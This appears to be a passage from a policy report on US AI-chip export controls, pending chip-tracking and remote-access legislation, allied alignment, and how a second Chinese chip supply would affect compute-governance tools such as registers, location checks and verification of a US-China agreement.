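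Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but finds its definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. Industry groups and foreign governments object to such broad new powers over an international service. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that controls on cloud computing will work only if BIS chooses their scope carefully and can enforce them technically. The act would also strengthen the legal basis for BIS's authority, which could matter if a data centre challenged the November rule in court.

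Other Senate bills would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, require the Commerce Department to track AI chips, and make allies match American controls on chipmaking tools. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a licence-review bill, the AI Overwatch Act. If a review law had been in force in 2025, Congress would have had a chance to block the H200 sales.

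Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that in mid-November lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The bill is a good route because Congress passes one every year, but measures can still be removed before it becomes law. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final law.

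### How far allies have aligned

The United States can't control chipmaking tools well by itself. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in other countries had used American restrictions to win business in China. When only American companies have to refuse a sale, China may buy a similar machine elsewhere, and the American toolmaker loses revenue that could fund research. The report recommended fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join in restricting sales.

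Japan and the Netherlands have gone furthest, each introducing its own licensing rules for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. The United States brought its rules closer to theirs that October, according to The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls*. In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its licensing to ASML's older NXT:1970 and NXT:1980 machines. The Dutch rules require a licence but don't ban sales, and ASML could still sell some of these machines to Chinese factories in 2025.

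In December 2024 the United States rewarded countries that had adopted similar export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions that let companies in countries such as Japan and the Netherlands follow their own governments' rules instead of the new American ones. The bill now in the Senate would rely more on pressure, which might close gaps faster but could also make allied governments less willing to share information about sales that Washington can't see.

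South Korea matters most for HBM. It didn't receive the same exemption for tools in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix stopped legal HBM sales to China because of American rules. Washington has considerable power over both companies, since they need American permission to bring equipment to their chip factories in China. South Korea has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, but membership doesn't oblige it to copy American export controls. South Korea has no equivalent ban on HBM sales, so they could resume if Washington loosened its rule to get a trade deal with Beijing.

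## What does a more diverse chip supply mean for compute governance?

Export controls determine which countries can get advanced chips. Compute governance is the broader idea that governments can use their control over computing power, or their knowledge of who has it, to regulate AI development anywhere, including at home. Most proposals assume that companies in the United States and allied countries supply nearly all the chips. More American chip designers would barely affect these proposals, but Chinese chips would weaken them, moderately if the chips stay in China and severely if Huawei sells them around the world.

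### Why chips appeal to regulators

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power to build AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can regulate computing power more easily than the rest. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and while one developer uses its full capacity nobody else can. Their argument rests on four properties of computing power:

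- It is detectable. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and only about 140 data centres in the world were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and compare their speed, memory and links.
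- Its supply is concentrated. TSMC made most of the leading chips with machines that only ASML sells, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues thought these properties could help governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules against reckless projects. They also listed weaknesses in this approach. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and some small, specialised models could be dangerous without needing a large data centre. Strict controls also give companies and countries a reason to evade them or build their own chip supply. They noted that the concentration of supply "could change over time".

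Other problems have emerged since 2024. Counting chips is easy only with access to sales records, and Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes. Even a perfect count can mislead, because H100-equivalents measure only theoretical performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a government can't rely on a security feature inside a chip if it doesn't trust the company that made the chip. Heim worked on both papers, so this criticism comes partly from within the field.

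### How the four properties hold up

Chip supply could become more diverse in three ways. More designers could have their chips made at TSMC, as AMD and Google do. China could build a separate supply and use it at home. Or it could make enough chips to sell them worldwide.

| Property | More designers at TSMC | Chinese chips used in China | Chinese chips sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Data centres are as visible as before | Data centres are still visible, but outsiders have no sales records | The same problem arises in every country that buys them |
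| Excludable | Washington can still refuse a sale | Beijing decides who gets chips, and Washington doesn't | A buyer that one government refuses can turn to the other |
| Quantifiable | Officials need records from more companies | Beijing can count the chips, while others have to estimate | A full count needs both governments' records |
| Concentrated | TSMC and three memory makers still supply nearly everyone | Each government oversees a concentrated supply of its own | Two concentrated supplies compete for customers |

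If more companies design chips for TSMC to make, regulators mostly face more paperwork. A regulator would need reports from perhaps ten companies instead of one, and could check them against TSMC's own records. It would also have to cover the many chips that Google and Amazon keep rather than sell. A register that tracked only TSMC's wafers would have missed Groq's first chip, however, because GlobalFoundries made it.

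Chinese data centres that use domestic chips may be easier to spot than Nvidia-based ones of equal computing power, because Huawei's systems use more electricity for the same work. The domestic supply is also very concentrated, since it depends mainly on Huawei and SMIC, so Beijing would have good means to govern AI through chips if it wanted to. If China relied on this supply, the United States and its allies would lose the ability to exclude Chinese developers and much of their ability to count the chips those developers have.

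Chinese exports would weaken compute governance the most because they would give buyers in other countries a choice. A government or company that disliked the conditions on Nvidia's chips could buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, or the reverse, so whichever country set stricter conditions would lose sales to the other. The United States and China would have to act jointly to reliably keep chips from a third country.

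That situation is still some way off while Huawei is short of chips at home. An overseas data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200,000 Ascend 950s, a hundred times as many Ascends as Huawei offered Egypt.

### What each tool needs from suppliers

The main tools of compute governance differ in how much help they need from the companies that make chips.

| Tool | What it needs from chip suppliers | What changes if the chips are Chinese |
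|---|---|---|
| Chip register | A serial number for each chip and a record of its first sale | Huawei or Beijing has to share the records |
| Location check | A secret key in the chip and software that answers a server | Huawei has to add the software and Beijing has to accept the server |
| Built-in limits | Changes to the chip, its basic software or its links | Huawei has to design them in |
| Reporting by cloud companies | Almost nothing | The country that hosts the data centre has to require it |
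| Training threshold | Accurate specifications | The developer's government has to enforce it |

A change of chip supplier affects cloud reporting and training thresholds least, because these rules apply to the companies that use the chips. A cloud company can report its largest customers whether it owns Nvidia chips or Ascends. But many big developers, including ByteDance and Meta, train on hardware they own, so a reporting rule has to cover them too.

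The chip supply still affects how easily a government can enforce such reporting abroad. Under the rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November, foreign data centres must monitor their Chinese customers or risk losing access to American chips. That threat has little effect on an operator that buys only Ascends. A local law, such as the AI chip disclosure law Malaysia is considering, would apply whichever chips an operator buys.

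### How much a register would miss

Sastry and colleagues suggested an international register of AI chips. Each designer would record a chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners would report when they resold or scrapped it. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the chips inside with the register.

Suppose such a register contained every chip Nvidia makes in 2026 and none of Huawei's. Using Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents, it would miss

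880,000 ÷ (23,000,000 + 880,000) ≈ 3.7%

of the two companies' combined computing power. The share would be smaller still if the register included Google's and AMD's chips. Adding Cambricon and the other Chinese designers to the missing chips would raise it to about 4.6%. By number of chips, however, the register would miss 20%, because Huawei needs many more chips for the same computing power. If Huawei reached Epoch AI's optimistic figures for 2030 and Nvidia made only as much as Epoch AI expects in 2028, 11% to 15% of the computing power would be missing.

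A worldwide share is reassuring partly because it hides the fact that nearly all the missing chips are in China. Even if all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had entered the mainland and appeared in the register, the register would have missed about 65% of the combined computing power of those chips and China's 2026 production. It would give a good picture of AI development in most of the world, but not in China, the country that American officials worry about most.

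### How large a training run could fit in the gap

A training threshold applies a rule to every model whose training takes more than a certain number of operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26, while the European Union presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risks above 10^25. The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is

threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

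An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of that speed, the calculation is

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Those chips would be 0.4% of Nvidia and Huawei's combined output in 2026 and 11% of Huawei's output alone. A register could therefore cover more than 96% of the computing power and still miss enough of it for several very large training runs at once.

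Weaker software would slow such a run but not prevent it. At the 30% of peak performance that Huawei reported for its Pangu model, the run would take 39 days. Meituan's reported cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators could reach 10^26 operations in about 99 days if each chip matched an Ascend 910C and ran at 30% of its peak.

Hiding the data centre would be harder than keeping the chips off a register. Based on the power use per chip implied by Humain's latest deal, Nvidia B300s with this much computing power would draw roughly 140 megawatts, and Ascends would probably draw considerably more. A developer could split the run among several smaller sites, but slow connections between them would make it take longer. Outsiders could probably find most of these buildings, but would struggle to establish which chips were inside and what they were being used for.

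Some leading models may never cross a threshold of 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses. MiniMax's M4 uses 66 billion weights per token, so its pre-training would reach the threshold only after about 250 trillion tokens, far more than the tens of trillions that developers have usually reported. Post-training adds to the total, but M4 may still be below the threshold. China's shortage of chips pushes its developers towards such efficient designs, so a threshold set for American models may exempt strong Chinese ones even if everyone reports honestly.

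### Checking where a chip is

A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, so a smuggler would have to extract the key to make it seem nearer.

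Ordinary network delays make it hard to tell with this method which side of a nearby border a chip is on. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline, and then the only sign of a problem is its failure to respond. The check also can't reveal who is using a chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting a cluster in Malaysia, since the chips would still be where they should be.

The tracking technology isn't specific to Nvidia. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to guard the TPUs in its own data centres against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is another reason that having more companies design chips for TSMC to make would make little difference.

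Industry and campaigners disagree about whether the checks are ready for millions of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the requirement, answers that prototypes already work on H100s and that Nvidia has described software checks as feasible to develop. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, has said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing. Foster sponsors the tracking bill, so he isn't neutral, but one of Nvidia's products supports his claim. In December 2025 the company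 announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that could indicate which country chips are in (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)).

These examples suggest that the basic check works when owners cooperate. They offer less evidence about how well it would resist a smuggler with physical access to the chip and months to attack it.

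### The Chip Security Act

Foster and other members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), but the bill became weaker as it advanced.

By June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the deadline was a year. Under that version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department could accept any of several methods:

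- Auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
- An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, regularly confirms that all its chips are accounted for.
- The chips answer location checks from a trusted server.

The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, in effect a national register, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Rehman also objects to the March version's "periodic" inspections, arguing that they should be random because a smuggler who knows the date can borrow or move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but both points are sound. The March version also required exporters to report failed checks, while the June version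 only allowed the department to require this.

The June version doesn't apply to chips in the United States. That makes sense for catching smugglers but would leave a very incomplete register, because the United States has bought 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. This gap is far larger than the one left by Huawei's chips.

It does treat American designers alike, because it covers chips by export classification rather than by company. The commerce secretary would assess foreign AI chips every year. The secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if the supply of foreign chips outside the rules was large enough and other export-control powers couldn't address it. A worldwide supply of Ascends could therefore end location checks on Nvidia's chips too.

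A senior House Republican released the text of the final defence bill on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it the same week. The bill requires businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the chip measures on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The measures therefore have a good chance of becoming law. If the bill still includes the one-year deadline, most exported chips won't need a check until the end of 2027.

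### Limits built into the chip

A location check only provides information. A built-in limit restricts what a chip can do, so it could enforce a rule directly. Sastry and colleagues discussed several forms:

- A networking cap would let a chip exchange data quickly with a small group of others and only slowly with the rest. Customers could still run finished models, but training a very large one would be slow.
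- Remote enforcement would let an authority disable or slow a chip that broke the rules.
- Multiparty control would let a large training run continue only while several parties approved it with cryptographic keys.

All three need the designer's cooperation, and they would disadvantage some designers more than others. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, so a networking cap would remove its main strength. Beijing would have little reason to accept a cap unless it allowed Huawei more connections than US designers.

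Congress has moved away from such limits. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster originally wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid licence. The June 2026 text states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to the chip for location checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that an earlier draft left measures such as slowing down chips for a later feasibility study. Buyers are more likely to accept a location check than a switch that somebody else controls, especially if they can buy chips without such a switch.

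### China's objections

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and pointed to American calls for tracking features in chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to add three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the US defence bill, saying they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

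Beijing's security concern about Nvidia's chips is reasonable, even though it also has a commercial reason to raise doubts that help Huawei. Location reports from every American chip in China would show Washington where much of the country's computing power is. The channel that delivers tracking software could also deliver other changes, and a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that it won't. American officials have made similar arguments about Huawei's telecommunications equipment for years.

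Tracking could therefore limit its own reach by speeding up the shift to Chinese chips. The effect is probably small now because Beijing is already rationing Nvidia's chips. It could be larger in third countries if Huawei had chips to sell, since a government worried about American surveillance might prefer Huawei's Ascend chips. That government would then have to consider whether Huawei could track them.

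### Verifying an agreement between the United States and China

If the two governments agreed that developers must test whether their most advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely, each would want proof that the other was complying. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking a country's declared activities and making sure that it has no undeclared ones. Ruling out undeclared activities means accounting for how known data centres are used and confirming that nobody has hidden other data centres or large collections of chips.

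They describe six largely independent methods of gathering evidence and limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. The table combines the two methods that rely on speaking to staff.

| Evidence | How it works | Does the chip's maker matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | A great deal, because the other side must trust the design and the factory |
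| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Somewhat, because each system needs its own analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computing done and compare it with the declared total | Somewhat, because they need to know each chip's efficiency |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Employees reveal violations or contradict the official account | No |
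| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | No |

Inspectors can use the sensors to audit a site's declared projects. If the site's electricity use implies 100 days of full-speed training and the declared projects account for 70, inspectors know that the other 30 days are unaccounted for. They can also rerun part of a declared project on a small cluster that both countries trust, to check that it produces the claimed result.

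#### Why two supply chains could make inspection harder

Features built into a chip can monitor what it runs most closely, but they are the hardest to use when each country distrusts the other's suppliers. American inspectors would have to examine Huawei's designs and confirm that SMIC's factories hadn't altered them, and Chinese inspectors would have to do the same for Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories. Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips might need to be replaced.

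Rerunning a project also becomes harder, because Ascend and Nvidia chips rarely give identical results. The trusted cluster would need both kinds of chip, or inspectors would need a reliable way to tell harmless differences from cheating.

Counting chips is the biggest difficulty. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to know Huawei's 2026 output to within about 11%. Public estimates of its 2025 output differed by a factor of four, perhaps because they counted different things. Factory records would help, but wafer counts alone wouldn't be enough because SMIC could understate the share of dies that work. If it declared 35% when the true share was 40%, Huawei could gain about 150,000 unreported Ascend 950s a year at the output assumed earlier. Inspectors would do better to count finished packages, after each chip has received its memory.

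The American side would also be hard to check. The same 100,000 H100-equivalents are only about 0.4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or about 26,000 of its chips. Chinese inspectors would need extremely accurate records to be sure that none of the many US data centres had an undeclared cluster of that size.

#### Why two supply chains could make a deal likelier

Control over its own chips could make China more willing to sign an agreement on AI compute. If Chinese laboratories depended on American chips, Washington could use features meant for verification to cut them off in a dispute. Baker and colleagues warn about mechanisms that can both verify and enforce an agreement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. The risk is smaller for a country that can supply itself. Each government could also require limits in its own chips without asking its companies to accept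 the other's.

Beijing would also find it easier to keep its promises. Smugglers hide Nvidia chips from Chinese officials as well as American ones, but Huawei has a record of which companies buy its Ascend chips. As Ascend chips replace smuggled ones, Beijing will know more about who has computing power in China and could share that information under an agreement.

A stronger Chinese chip supply could also make a negotiated limit more attractive to the United States. As long as Washington can hold China back by refusing to sell it chips, it has less reason to accept limits on American companies in exchange for limits on Chinese ones. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union each built their own missiles and still agreed to inspect one another's sites, although missiles are much easier to count than chips.

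Better Chinese chips could instead weaken China's incentive to accept inspections. China wants better chips than it can make, so the United States could offer to sell it American ones in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues note that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, American companies might sell more of them without harming national security. The offer of American chips will lose value as Huawei catches up, and a self-sufficient China might see no reason to admit inspectors.

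The technical argument has more evidence behind it. Two supply chains make chips harder to count and built-in features harder to trust. But network taps and sensors can be added to existing chips from either country, so a separate Chinese supply doesn't make verification impossible. Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get round these devices until researchers have developed them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, and could start while engineers test the devices on both Nvidia and Ascend clusters.
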